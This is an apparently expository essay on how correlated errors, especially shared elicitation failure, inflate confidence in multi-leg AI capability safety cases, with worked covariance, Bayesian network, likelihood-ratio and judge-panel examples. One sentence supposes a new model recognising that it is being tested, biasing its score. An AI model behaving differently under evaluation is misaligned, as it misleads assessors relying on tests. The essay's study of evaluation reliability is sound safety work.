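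The GUM is not entirely consistent on this point. Its main text says that correlations cannot be ignored if they are present and significant, but the annex lists having too little information to evaluate a covariance as one of three grounds for taking it to be zero. That may be a reasonable convention for a laboratory that has already eliminated the obvious common causes, but it would be a bad one for a safety case, because the assessor who had investigated the dependence least could claim the most confidence. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), a newer introduction to the whole set of documents, is closer to what an assessor needs. It warns that unjustified simplifications, such as omitting dependencies between inputs, can lead to wrong decisions about whether something meets its specification, and claiming that a model falls below a capability threshold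 is this kind of decision.

### Two legs with half their error in common

In the hypothetical safety case, the automated task suite and the human trial each put the model's ability 2 units below the threshold, with a variance of 1. Let T be the model's true ability, and write the two legs as:

X₁ = T + S + P₁

X₂ = T + S + P₂

S is the shared error, which comes from elicitation. P₁ is the suite's private error, from artificial tasks or faulty scoring, and P₂ is the trial's, perhaps from unrepresentative participants. Suppose that S, P₁ and P₂ are independent and that each has a variance of 0.5. (All the numbers for this example are invented, and the calculations are illustrations.)

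Each leg's variance is 0.5 + 0.5, or 1, as before. The shared-input rule gives a covariance of 0.5, and dividing by the two standard deviations of 1 gives a correlation of 0.5. For the average of the two legs, each sensitivity is one half:

u²(average) = ¼ (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5) = 0.75

If the legs were independent, the last term would be zero and the variance would be 0.5. The standard deviation of the average is 0.87 when the calculation includes the shared error and 0.71 when it doesn't. The estimate is 2 units below the threshold either way, but the assessor has less reason to trust it when the shared error is included.

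Adding more legs of the same kind helps little. With n legs, the average has a variance of 0.5 + 0.5/n, because averaging shrinks the private errors but not the shared one.

| Legs averaged | Variance with the shared error | Variance if the legs were independent | Number of independent legs that would do as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 1.6 |
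| 10 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 0.01 | 1.98 |

With these numbers, averaging any number of legs that share the elicitation error leaves more variance than averaging two independent ones. Halving the variance of S would lower the variance of the two original legs' average from 0.75 to 0.5, while adding a hundred tests that share S would leave it above 0.5.

The legs may not depend equally on elicitation. The human participants might find better prompts than the testers did, so that a one-unit shortfall in elicitation lowers the suite's result by one unit but the trial's by only half a unit. The covariance is then 1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If the trial's total variance is still 1, the average has a variance of 0.625. JCGM notes that laboratories sometimes find sensitivities by experiment, changing one input while holding the others fixed. A developer could similarly weaken the elicitation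 on purpose and record how far each test's result drops.

Timing can also affect how much error two measurements share. In van der Veen and colleagues' account of calibrating two weights, the error from air buoyancy is shared if the laboratory calibrates both on the same day, and nearly private if the weather has changed in between. Two tests that use the same prompts and tools in the same week probably share more error than two tests run by separate teams months apart.

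The derivation assumed errors that average zero, which is unrealistic because failed elicitation can only make a model look weaker than it is. Physical measurements can have one-sided errors too. For example, a device for measuring the height of a column of liquid reads too high if it leans in any direction. For such errors, JCGM corrects the estimate for the average error and then propagates the variance around that average. An assessor who expects the testers to have missed half a unit of ability should therefore move both estimates from 2 units below the threshold to 1.5 below before combining them. Averaging the estimates won't remove that half unit, since it affects both.

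### Drawing the assumption as a node

The same calculation can be drawn as a network, which is easier to manage when a safety case has many legs and several shared assumptions. In *Gaussian Influence Diagrams*, Shachter and Kenley (1989) developed networks in which each node is a normally distributed quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity depends on another. They also gave algorithms for converting between such a network and a covariance matrix, the table of all the variances and covariances. In the hypothetical case, the shared error S has an arrow into each leg, which makes it a parent of both.

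To specify a Gaussian network, the user must give each node a mean, a weight for each incoming arrow, and the variance it would still have if its parents were fixed (Geiger and Heckerman, 1994, *Learning Gaussian Networks*). For the leg errors in the example, the arrows from S have a weight of 1 and the remaining variance is 0.5.

Everything else follows from these numbers. *Learning big Gaussian Bayesian networks* (2019) has the formula in matrix form:

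Σ = (I − B)⁻ᵀ Ω (I − B)⁻¹

Σ is the covariance matrix, B holds the arrow weights, Ω holds the variance that each node adds on its own account, and I is the identity matrix. The superscript −1 means the inverse, and −T the inverse with rows and columns swapped. In practice this amounts to following arrows, and *Entropy and the Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Bayesian Networks* (2023) describes a closely related construction as carrying the variances along the paths of the network. To find the covariance of two nodes, take each source that has a path to both. Multiply the weights along each path, add up the results where there are several paths to the same node, and multiply the two totals by the variance that the source adds. Then sum over the sources. (A node counts as a source for itself, with a weight of 1.)

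Castillo and Kjærulff (2003), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Gaussian Bayesian Networks Using a Symbolic-Numerical Technique*, work through an example with the flow of water at four points on a river. The flow at A helps predict the flows at B and C, with weights of 1 and 2. Those two predict the flow at D, with weights of 1 each. A has a variance of 4, and B, C and D add 1, 4 and 1 of their own. This gives B a variance of 5 and C a variance of 20. B and C have only A in common, so their covariance is 1 × 2 × 4, or 8. The variance of D is then 5 + 20 + 2 × 8 + 1, or 42.

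Erasing A from the diagram while keeping the correct variances for B and C would leave out their covariance and put the variance of D at 26. Measuring the flow at A instead removes the covariance between B and C, and the variance of D falls to 6. A common cause makes two quantities move together only while it is unknown, which is why it helps to keep both legs conditional on full elicitation, as Herd and colleagues' scheme allows.

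The network also prevents contradictions, because arrow weights and positive variances always produce a valid covariance matrix. Suppose instead that an assessor fills in the matrix directly, giving legs A and B a correlation of 0.9, B and C also 0.9, and A and C zero. Each figure sounds possible, but the three are inconsistent. If each leg has a variance of 1, the law gives A − B + C a variance of 3 − 1.8 − 1.8, or −0.6, and a variance cannot be negative. Geiger and Heckerman observe that people who assess a matrix directly have to repair it with ad hoc adjustments to the stated correlations.

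### When the shared node goes missing

Statisticians often describe combining evidence in terms of precision, which is 1 divided by the variance, because precisions add. Alag and Agogino (1996), in *Inference Using Message Propagation and Topology Transformation in Vector Gaussian Continuous Networks*, derive this for a quantity with several pieces of evidence below it in a network. The derivation assumes the pieces are independent once the quantity is known. The task suite and the trial don't meet that condition, because they would still share the elicitation error even if the assessor knew the model's true ability.

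If the network includes the shared node, the precisions still add correctly. Given the shared error, each leg has a variance of 0.5, or a precision of 2, so together they have a precision of 4. But nobody knows the shared error, and averaging over its possible values reduces the precision to 1.33. The variance is then 1/1.33, or 0.75, which matches the law of propagation.

If an assessor leaves out the node for the shared elicitation error and draws only the ability and the two legs, they would naturally include that error in each leg's variance, bringing each to 1. Adding the two precisions of 1 gives 2, so the combined variance comes out at 0.5, which is too low because the two legs share that error. A reviewer who checks each leg's stated uncertainty against its evidence will find nothing wrong, because both variances are correct and only the link between the legs is missing.

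Including the node is not always enough, because some software handles it badly. A popular method called belief propagation updates each node using summaries from its neighbours, and repeats until the numbers stop changing. It gives exact answers if no more than one path connects any two nodes. In the hypothetical case, two paths connect ability and the shared error, one through the suite and one through the trial, and they form a loop. As Alag and Agogino note, the original scheme for continuous quantities assumes that a node's parents are uncorrelated, and loops violate that assumption.

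*Correctness of Belief Propagation in Gaussian Graphical Models of Arbitrary Topology* (Weiss and Freeman, 2001) proves that if belief propagation converges on a Gaussian network with loops, the means are correct whatever the network's shape, but the variances can be wrong.

In the two-leg example, the method finds the correct estimate, 2 units below the threshold, but understates the variance. (This is again an illustrative calculation, with no prior leaning about the model's ability.) After the first round of updates, its variance for the model's ability is 0.5, the same figure an assessor would get by deleting the shared node. After the second round it is 0.44, and it settles at 0.43. The true variance is 0.75. Repeating the updates makes the answer worse because the software uses the suite's estimate of ability to infer the elicitation error from the trial's result, then treats that inference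 as fresh evidence when it returns to the suite. The software therefore double counts each leg's evidence, as a careless safety case would.

Weiss and Freeman mention that the same looping method decodes turbo codes, which carry data over noisy channels at close to the theoretical limit. A decoder mainly has to find the right message, so a poor variance may do little harm, but in a safety case the variance is the reason for doing the calculation. Few safety cases are large enough to need the shortcut. Castillo and Kjærulff give exact formulas that update the whole covariance matrix one observation at a time, and an ordinary computer can apply them to hundreds of nodes. Alag and Agogino's remedy is to merge correlated quantities into one node that tracks their covariance. Merging ability and the shared error in this way removes the loop.

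### Shared errors cancel in a comparison

Covariance does not always increase uncertainty. The last term of the law contains the product of the two sensitivities, and in a difference one of them is negative. Suppose that a developer runs a new model and its predecessor through the same task suite, with the same elicitation, and wants to know how much more able the new one is. Each score has a variance of 1, of which 0.5 is the shared error. The variance of the difference is:

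1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1

The shared error lowers both scores by the same amount, so it cancels when they are compared, leaving only the private errors. Treating the scores as independent would give 2, so an assessor who ignored the covariance would be too cautious here.

The same effect appears when laboratories compare their results. In an example from van der Veen and colleagues, three laboratories measure the same thing, each with a variance of 1, and use the mean of their results as the reference value. The mean has a variance of 1/3. Each laboratory then wants the variance of the difference between its own result and the mean. That variance is 2/3, not the 4/3 obtained by adding the two variances, because the laboratory's own result is part of the mean.

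Because the shared error cancels in a difference, a safety case can have better support for "the new model is hardly more capable than the old one" than for "the new model is below the threshold", even though both claims come from the same tests. Adding the measured difference to the old model's score does not give the threshold claim that better support if the old score came from the same suite and the same elicitation. The sum is then just the new model's score, including all of the shared error.

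The step works only if there is separate evidence about the old model, such as a long record of use outside the laboratory. Suppose this evidence estimates the old model's ability with a variance of 0.25, and the suite is long enough to make its private error negligible. Estimating the new model's ability through the old model then gives a variance of about 0.25, while the new model's own score still has the variance of 0.5 that comes from elicitation.

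Even then, the error cancels only to the extent that it affects both models equally. If incomplete elicitation lowers the new model's score one and a half times as much as the old model's, half of the shared error remains in the difference and adds 0.125 to its variance. If the new model recognises that it is being tested where the old model didn't, the resulting error affects only the new model's score and doesn't cancel.

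## Measuring how much the confidence was overcounted

In the running example, the shared elicitation error raises the variance of the average from 0.5 to 0.75. An assessor can't read a loss of confidence straight off those figures, because confidence is the probability that the model's ability lies below the threshold. Laboratories face the same step when they decide whether a product meets a specification, and JCGM (2012) sets out the method. If the remaining uncertainty follows a normal curve, then for an upper limit:

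confidence = Φ(z), where z = (limit − estimate) / standard uncertainty

Φ(z) is the share of the area under a normal curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its centre, and the doubt is 1 − Φ(z). For a lower limit, the limit is subtracted from the estimate. In one of JCGM's examples, a metal drinks container must withstand a pressure of 490 kPa. A test measures its bursting strength as 509.7 kPa with a standard uncertainty of 8.6 kPa, so z is 19.7/8.6, or 2.3. There is a 99% chance that the container met the specification before the test destroyed it.

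### The overcount factor

In the running example, whose numbers are invented, the estimate is always 2 units below the threshold, so only the standard deviation changes. One leg gives a z of 2 and the doubt of 2.3% found earlier. Averaging two legs with independent errors gives a z of 2.83 and a doubt of 0.23%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the z is 2.31 and the doubt is 1.05%.

The overcount factor is the doubt with dependence included, divided by the doubt computed as if the legs were independent. Here it is 1.05/0.23, or about 4.5.

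| Correlation between the legs' errors | Variance of the average | z | Doubt | Overcount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.83 | 0.23% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.31 | 1.05% | 4.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.11 | 1.75% | 7.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.28% | 9.7 |

An assessor who assumes independence believes that the human trial reduced the doubt remaining after the task suite by 90%. The trial reduced it by a little more than half if the correlation is 0.5, and by less than a quarter if the correlation is 0.8.

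These figures assume a flat prior, meaning that before the tests the assessor considered every level of ability across the relevant range about equally likely. JCGM similarly requires prior information to be "meagre" compared with what the measurement supplies. This assumption is often reasonable for a drinks container but less so for a frontier model, since new models usually improve on old ones and an assessor may expect the latest to be near or above the threshold.

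Suppose the assessor's best guess before testing was 1 unit above the threshold, with a variance of 4. Adding precisions then gives a doubt of 0.62% if the legs are independent and 2.7% if their correlation is 0.5. Both doubts are more than two and a half times their flat-prior values, but the overcount factor is 4.4, almost the same as before. With a vague prior like this one, the factor is more reliable than either doubt. A very firm prior would shrink the factor towards 1, because the evidence would then change the assessor's doubt very little in either calculation.

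### How many independent legs the evidence is worth

Another way to express the loss is to ask how many independent legs would have done as well. Take n legs, each with variance v, and let every pair have correlation r. The law of propagation gives the average a variance of:

(n v + n(n − 1) r v) / n² = v (1 + (n − 1) r) / n

With m independent legs, the variance would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of legs:

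m = n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) also obtained this result by equating the two variances. For two legs with a correlation of 0.5, it gives the 1.33 found earlier. As n grows, m approaches but never exceeds 1/r. *Think More or Read More?* (2026), on how AI systems should divide a reasoning budget, calls this "the classical correlation ceiling". The ceiling is 5 legs at a correlation of 0.2, 2 at 0.5 and 1.25 at 0.8. Clemen and Winkler describe such bounds as "remarkably low". In *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) still found it surprising how little an extra correlated expert usually adds.

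In the running example the ceiling is 2, so an assessor who treats the two legs as independent is claiming a level of confidence that more tests of the same kind could approach but never reach. Adding a third leg with a variance of 1 and errors independent of the first two would bring the total to 2.33 independent legs, which is more than any number of further variants of the task suite could provide.

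Researchers have recently measured these correlations in panels of AI models that judge other models' answers, using questions with known correct answers to identify the judges' errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.18 independent judges. The first five were already worth 1.96, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise the total above about 2.6. *SynthAVE* (2026), which studied product labelling for online shops, estimates that 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. At the within-family correlation, judges from one family would be worth fewer than two independent judges,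 however many new prompts were added.

Some of this shared error may come from the answer key. Kohli's key was the majority view of 100 human annotators, and a third of the questions were among those people disagreed on most. If the majority was wrong about a question, good judges would all appear to fail on it. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested the effect of a faulty key by flipping up to 10% of their labels at random. The average correlation among their ten judges rose only from 0.208 to 0.226, although systematic mistakes in a key could raise it more than random flips do.

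Judges from different companies still made correlated errors. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which makes the three equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. Adding five weaker open-weight models to a panel of six frontier models raised the panel's effective number of independent judges from 1.88 to 3.83.

They also worked out what ignoring the correlation does to a conclusion. In one comparison of two systems, 1,000 votes by ten judges on 100 pairs of answers put one system ahead by 2.03 standard deviations if every vote counted as independent. The lead was 1.52 if each pair counted once. With a flat prior, those figures correspond to doubts of 2.1% and 6.4%, an overcount factor of three. (Hossain and colleagues give the two z values but not the doubts.)

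The effective number is easy to misuse because it doesn't measure how good each leg is. Hossain and colleagues' panel of three frontier judges had an effective number of 1.41 and reached the right verdict by majority 93.3% of the time. A mixed panel of eleven had an effective number of 3.83 but was right only 91.5% of the time. The effective number also comes out too high if the method for estimating r leaves out an error common to every leg. In *On the meaning of independence in climate science*, Annan and Hargreaves (2017) discuss an estimate that one collection of climate models contained eight effectively independent ones. If so, the chance that all eight erred on the same side of the truth would be 1 in 128, and the models' range for the warming caused by doubled carbon dioxide, 2.1 to 4.4 °C, would be a 99% interval. Annan and Hargreaves find that hard to believe, given the limitations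 common to all climate models.

### The version for a true-or-false claim

Often the assessor has no common scale of ability, only a claim and some evidence for it. The usual measure of the evidence's strength is then the likelihood ratio, how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. If the claim starts at even odds, a leg with a ratio of 20:1 leaves a 1 in 21 (4.8%) chance that the claim is false. A second such leg, if independent, raises the odds to 400:1. Adding the logarithms of the two ratios is equivalent to multiplying the ratios.

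For dependent legs the sum of logarithms is too large, and there is a simple correction if the legs produce normally distributed scores. Suppose that each score averages +μ if the claim is true and −μ if it is false, with variance σ² either way, and that any two scores have correlation r once the truth of the claim is fixed. A single score x has a log likelihood ratio of 2μx/σ². The total of n scores, t, averages +nμ or −nμ and has a variance of nσ²(1 + (n − 1)r), so its log likelihood ratio is:

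(2μt/σ²) / (1 + (n − 1) r)

The part in the first brackets is what an assessor would get by adding up the legs' separate log likelihood ratios. Adding therefore overstates the evidence by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. (Nothing is lost by using the total, since the legs are interchangeable.)

For two 20:1 legs, the natural logarithm of each ratio is 3.00 and the sum is 5.99. At a correlation of 0.5, the assessor divides the sum by 1.5 to get 3.99, or odds of about 54:1.

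| Correlation given the truth | Combined likelihood ratio | Doubt from even prior odds | Overcount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400:1 | 0.25% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 54:1 | 1.8% | 7.3 |
| 0.8 | 28:1 | 3.5% | 14 |
| 1 | 20:1 | 4.8% | 19 |

Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, derives the same correction for experts who state probabilities. The weight on each expert's log odds shrinks to 1/(1 + (n − 1)r), and the weights add up to the effective number, with the same ceiling of 1/r. In an example adapted from Kahn, two well-calibrated forecasters give an event chances of 70% and 80%, when the prior chance was even. If they are independent, their forecasts reinforce each other and the combined chance is 90%. If their correlation is 0.95, they are close to being one forecaster, and the combined chance is 76%, between the two forecasts.

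Kahn also simulated ten experts at correlations of 0, 0.2 and 0.5. Treating them as independent worked as well as the full model at zero correlation, but its score fell steeply as the correlation and the number of experts rose. At 0.5, averaging the probabilities did about as well as the full model. That gives some support to Herd and colleagues' rule of averaging when evidence is dependent, though at lower correlations averaging wasted information.

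Prior confidence can also be counted twice. Suppose an assessor begins 90% confident (odds of 9:1) and either leg alone would raise this to 95% (19:1). Multiplying 19 by 19 gives 361:1, but this counts the original 9:1 twice. Each leg's own likelihood ratio is only 19/9, or about 2.1, so two independent legs raise the odds to about 40:1. Double-counting the prior therefore understates the doubt nearly ninefold, at 0.28% instead of 2.4%, even though the legs have nothing in common. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* (Salinas and Stanford, 2024) gives a formula for combining two such probabilities, which includes a term that divides out the extra copy of the prior. Kahn remarks that accounts of independent pooling often neglect this term.

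### Two good tests ought to agree

These formulas require the correlation between the legs' errors, the correlation that remains once the truth is fixed. Probably the most common mistake is to use the correlation between the legs' results instead. Two accurate thermometers agree all year because both follow the weather, and that agreement is no reason to discount one of them.

Salinas and Stanford illustrate the difference with a woman called Carol and her dog. Carol is home 60% of the time after six in the evening and 20% of the time before. Whatever the hour, the dog barks with a probability of 0.1 when she is home and 0.6 when she is out. Silence and a late hour therefore tend to occur together, but only because both are more likely when Carol is home. Once we know whether she is home, the hour doesn't help predict the barking. The two clues are independent evidence about Carol, and someone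 who doesn't know whether she is home can combine them without discounting either. Carol is home 40% of the time overall. Either clue alone raises the probability that she is home to 60%, and both together raise it to 77%.

Using the correlation between scores in place of the correlation between errors can cause a large mistake. Suppose that a developer runs the task suite and the human trial on many models whose true abilities have a variance of 9, and that each test has an error variance of 1. Even if the errors are independent, the two sets of scores have a correlation of 9/10, or 0.9. An assessor who put 0.9 into the formula would count the two legs as 1.05 independent legs and report a doubt of 2.0% in the running example, instead of the correct 0.23%. If half of each test's error variance came from elicitation, as in the running example, the correlation between the errors would rise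 from 0 to 0.5, but the correlation between the scores would rise only from 0.9 to 0.95.

Broomell and Budescu come close to this mistake in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*. They cite thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine whose forecasts of how many pages it would sell in each of several years had an average correlation of 0.60. From this and similar figures, they conclude that consulting many experts often isn't worthwhile. Putting 0.60 into Clemen and Winkler's formula would make the thirteen equivalent to 1.6 independent experts. But some of that correlation presumably reflects real changes in sales that all of them foresaw, rather than shared errors. The mistake is easy to make because Hogarth's formula for how closely an average forecast tracks the truth has the same algebraic form and does use the correlation between forecasts.

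Annan and Hargreaves raise a similar objection to giving less weight to climate models whose output resembles that of others. Models that agree because they are accurate would lose weight to much worse ones. Annan and Hargreaves suggest asking whether one piece of evidence would still help to predict the other if the truth were known. In the running example, the assessor would imagine knowing the model's true ability and then learning that the task suite had scored it too low. If that would make a low result in the trial more likely, the errors are correlated. Annan and Hargreaves take a subjective view of probability, on which someone who can't say how one result would improve the prediction of the other must treat the two as independent. This rule is awkward for a safety case because it rewards an assessor for not thinking about elicitation.

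Medical researchers make the comparison with patient data. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* counts agreement between two tests as dependence only where it exceeds what their known accuracy predicts. Among healthy subjects, for example, it multiplies the two tests' chances of a correct negative and subtracts the result from the observed share of subjects who test negative on both. *Defining the True Sensitivity of Culture for the Diagnosis of Melioidosis*, a study of a bacterial infection, fitted a model that assumed five tests were independent given the patient's true condition. The model predicted that 49 patients would test positive on all five, but 69 did. Sick patients should test positive, so the expected 49 are no sign of overcounting, but the surplus of 20 suggests that the tests share errors.

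The correlation between two estimates on a scale has to be measured with the model's true ability held fixed. If the evidence is instead for a true-or-false claim, such as that the model's ability is below a threshold, only the truth of the claim has to be held fixed. The two correlations can differ because models below the threshold still vary in ability, so their scores on two tests will be correlated even if the errors are independent.

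A true-or-false claim also has two correlations, one for when it is true and one for when it is false. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* defines both, for patients with and without the disease, while Kahn's model assumes they are equal. When a model has passed both legs, the correlation when the claim is false matters more, because it affects how often a dangerous model would pass both.

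### The overcount grows with the confidence claimed

As the comparison of Bloomfield and Rushby's strong and weak legs showed, dependence multiplies the doubt by more when the claimed confidence is high. To see how quickly the effect grows, keep the running example's correlation of 0.5 and vary only how far below the threshold the two legs place the model:

| Units below the threshold | Doubt if independent | Doubt at correlation 0.5 | Overcount factor |
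|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 13 | 1 in 8 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1 in 430 | 1 in 96 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 3,800 | 24 |
| 4 | 1 in 130 million | 1 in 520,000 | 250 |

Far from its centre, a normal curve shrinks roughly as e^(−z²/2). If the legs are d units below the threshold, z² is 2d² when they are independent and 1.33d² when their correlation is 0.5. The exponents therefore differ by d²/3, so the overcount factor grows roughly as e^(d²/3).

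The effect is easier to see with likelihood ratios. A correlation of 0.5 between two legs divides the combined log likelihood ratio by 1.5, which removes a third of it. If the prior odds are even, the overcount factor is then approximately the cube root of the claimed odds, or about 7 for a claim of 400:1. Two legs of 1,000:1 each appear to give odds of a million to one, but the corrected odds are 10,000:1, so the factor is 100.

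Panels of voters behave in the same way. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, warn that unanimous advisers look the same to a user whether all are right or all are wrong. Take 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If they are independent, all of them will be wrong about once in 21 million questions. In the kind of correlated panel that Sasahara and colleagues simulate, where hidden normal scores determine the votes, a correlation of only 0.2 between those scores raises this to about once in 2,000. At 0.5 it is about once in 70. (These rates are calculated here for illustration.)

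Kohli's nine judges show the pattern in real data. Across all questions, a majority of independent judges of the same quality should have been wrong about 6% of the time, but the panel's majority was wrong 28% of the time, between four and five times as often. On the 319 questions where the judges were unanimous, independence implied an error rate of 0.01%, but the panel was wrong 9.1% of the time, an overcount factor of about 900. That factor is based on only 29 wrong verdicts, but it would still be over 400 even if half of them were due to errors in the answer key.

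## Checking the result when assumptions are either true or false

The covariance calculation treated failed elicitation as an error that could be of any size, but many premises in a safety case are either true or false. Herd and colleagues define a claim as a true-or-false statement and an assumption as a condition that the argument takes as true. A specification, for example, is either right or wrong, and if it is wrong, the leg that depends on it may be worthless. A normal distribution describes such premises badly, but covariance still works, and for two legs it needs fewer assumptions than it did with normal errors.

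Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) worked out the arithmetic in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, with nuclear protection system software in mind. The safety case for Britain's Sizewell B power station had already used a two-legged argument about such software. A typical claim is that the software fails on fewer than one in 1,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion when the plant needs it to act.

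### What one leg leaves in doubt

Suppose that engineers test the software on about 4,600 demands and see no failures. That is enough for 99% confidence in the claim, provided that the tests represent real operation. Let a be the doubt that remains if this assumption holds, here 1%, and let p be the probability that the assumption is false. In the worst case, the claim is false whenever the assumption is, so:

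doubt from one leg ≤ a(1 − p) + p

If p is also 1%, the doubt is about 2%, twice the doubt from the test result alone. More tests would reduce a but not p, so engineers add a second leg with a different assumption to reduce the doubt further.

### A bound that is linear in the covariance

Now take two statistical legs. Each leaves a doubt of a if its assumption holds, and each assumption is false with probability p. Let r be the probability that both are false. (In the formula for the effective number of legs, r stood for a correlation, but here it is a probability.) If at least one assumption holds, Bloomfield and Littlewood put the doubt at a, which is cautious because it gives no extra credit when both legs are valid. If neither holds, they treat the claim as false. The first case has probability 1 − r and the second has probability r, so:

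doubt from two legs ≤ a(1 − r) + r = a + (1 − a)r

With a and p both at 0.1, one leg gives 81% confidence. Two legs give 89.1% if r is 0.01, 85.5% if r is 0.05, and 81% if r is 0.1. When r is 0.1, the assumptions always fail together, so the second leg adds no confidence.

Bloomfield and Littlewood first state this bound for assumptions that are never both true. Their figures don't meet this condition, since two such assumptions would each have to be false at least half the time. But the bound holds without this condition, because the two cases above cover every possibility.

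The covariance *c* enters here as it did for the true-or-false statements A and B earlier. If each assumption scores 1 when it fails and 0 when it holds, *c* is the average product of the two scores, r, minus the product of their averages, p²:

r = p² + *c*

doubt from two legs ≤ a + (1 − a)p² + (1 − a)*c*

With a and p at 0.1, the bound on doubt is 0.109 + 0.9*c*, where *c* is the covariance. The three values of r correspond to covariances of 0, 0.04 and 0.09, or correlations of 0, 0.44 and 1. Each extra 0.01 of covariance raises the bound by 0.9 percentage points, whatever the starting covariance.

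This linear relationship is exact, not an approximation near one point. Once p is fixed, the covariance *c* determines the probability of every combination. Both assumptions fail with probability p² + *c*, each fails alone with probability p(1 − p) − *c*, and both hold with probability (1 − p)² + *c*. Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues (2022) point out in *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* that two probabilities and a correlation completely describe a pair of true-or-false events, which is not so for continuous quantities. The assessor previously had to assume normal errors to turn a variance into a confidence figure, but two true-or-false assumptions require no choice of distribution. This is the theory's strongest support for using covariance in safety cases.

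The line stays straight if the assessor gives two valid legs more credit than Bloomfield and Littlewood's bound does. Only its starting point and slope change. The table shows the total doubt under three treatments, again with a and p at 0.1. (Bloomfield and Littlewood give the top row and the first figure in the bottom row, and the rest are illustrative calculations.)

| Doubt remaining if both assumptions hold | r = 0.01 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.1 |
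|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, as with one valid leg | 10.9% | 14.5% | 19% |
| 1%, if the evidence in the two legs errs independently | 3.6% | 6.9% | 10.9% |
| None | 2.8% | 6% | 10% |

The 3.6% doubt in the middle row is the product of two single-leg doubts of 19%, and complete dependence between the assumptions triples it. In the top row, complete dependence raises the doubt only by a factor of 1.7, because the cautious treatment of two valid legs already keeps the result at 10% or more. An assessor who uses the original bound to look for overcounting may therefore underestimate it.

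The bound is also demanding, because keeping doubt below 1% in a two-leg argument requires both a and r to be below 1%. Two independent assumptions that each have a 10% chance of failing put r at exactly 1%, which is already too high. *Confidence* (Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, 2007) derives an expression of the same form in a different way. If an expert has a doubt of x that a system's failure probability is below y, the chance that it fails on the next demand could be as high as x + y − xy. To support a requirement of one failure in 1,000 demands by claiming a failure probability below one in 10,000, the expert needs 99.91% confidence in that claim.

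Negative covariance would help, but only a little is possible. Bloomfield and Littlewood consider assumptions chosen to fail together half as often as independent ones would, which raises confidence from 89.1% to 89.55%. If the assumptions could never fail together, it would be 90%. *Bernoulli Correlations and Cut Polytopes* (2017) gives −p/(1 − p) as the lowest possible correlation between two events that each have probability p, where p is at most one half. For p = 0.1, the correlation can therefore be as low as −0.11 but as high as 1. Choosing the assumptions well can add at most 0.9 percentage points to the confidence, whereas unnoticed dependence can reduce it by up to 8.1.

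### Legs with unequal doubts

Two legs rarely leave the same doubt. Let d₁ and d₂ be the probabilities that the first and second legs fail to establish the claim, and let ρ be the correlation between those failures. With the covariance written in terms of ρ, the same rule gives the probability that both fail:

joint doubt = d₁d₂ + ρ√(d₁(1 − d₁)d₂(1 − d₂))

Miralles-Dolz and colleagues trace this formula to a 1995 paper by Lucas on how often borrowers default together. The square root is the product of the two standard deviations, which are 0.218 and 0.3 for doubts of 5% and 10%. The joint doubt is 0.5% if the legs are independent and about 2.5% if their correlation is 0.3, an overcount factor of nearly five.

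If the two legs have doubts of 5% and 10%, a correlation of 1 would make the joint doubt 7%. That is impossible, because the legs can't both fail more often than the stronger one fails. The joint doubt can be at most 5%, which the formula gives when ρ is about 0.69. Perfect correlation requires two events that always happen together and are therefore equally likely, but here at least half of the weaker leg's failures must occur while the stronger leg is sound. The maximum correlation is the square root of the ratio between the two odds of failure, smaller over larger, and it falls quickly as the legs become more unequal. For doubts of 1% and 10% it is 0.30. An assessor may take a correlation of 0.3 to mean mild dependence, but for those two legs it means that the stronger one never fails without the weaker.

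When two probabilities make a stated correlation impossible, Miralles-Dolz and colleagues' software returns the nearest possible joint probability so that a long calculation can keep running. In a safety case, it would be better to go back to whoever supplied the figures, since the correlation or at least one of the two probabilities must be wrong.

A shared assumption leads directly to a covariance. Suppose that elicitation fails with probability s, that a failure defeats both legs, and that everything else that can go wrong is private to one leg and independent. Then:

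*c* = (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) × s/(1 − s)

In this illustrative calculation, the legs have doubts of 5% and 10%, and each figure includes the same 2% chance (s) that elicitation failed. The covariance is then 0.017 and the joint doubt is 2.2%, more than four times what it would be if the legs were independent. The 2% accounts for nearly all of the joint doubt, so an assessor who can estimate s doesn't have to guess a correlation.

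Legs can also depend on each other when nobody can name a premise they share. Bloomfield and Littlewood remark that finding one assumption false would suggest that the engineers "do not understand things well" in general, which casts doubt on the other assumption too. Suppose the case is equally likely to have been prepared by a competent team or a poor one, and each leg's doubt is 1% if the team is competent and 9% if it is poor. The average doubt in each leg is 5%. Even if the legs fail independently for any given team, the joint doubt is the average of 0.01% and 0.81%, which is 0.41%. Multiplying 5% by 5% would give only 0.25%.

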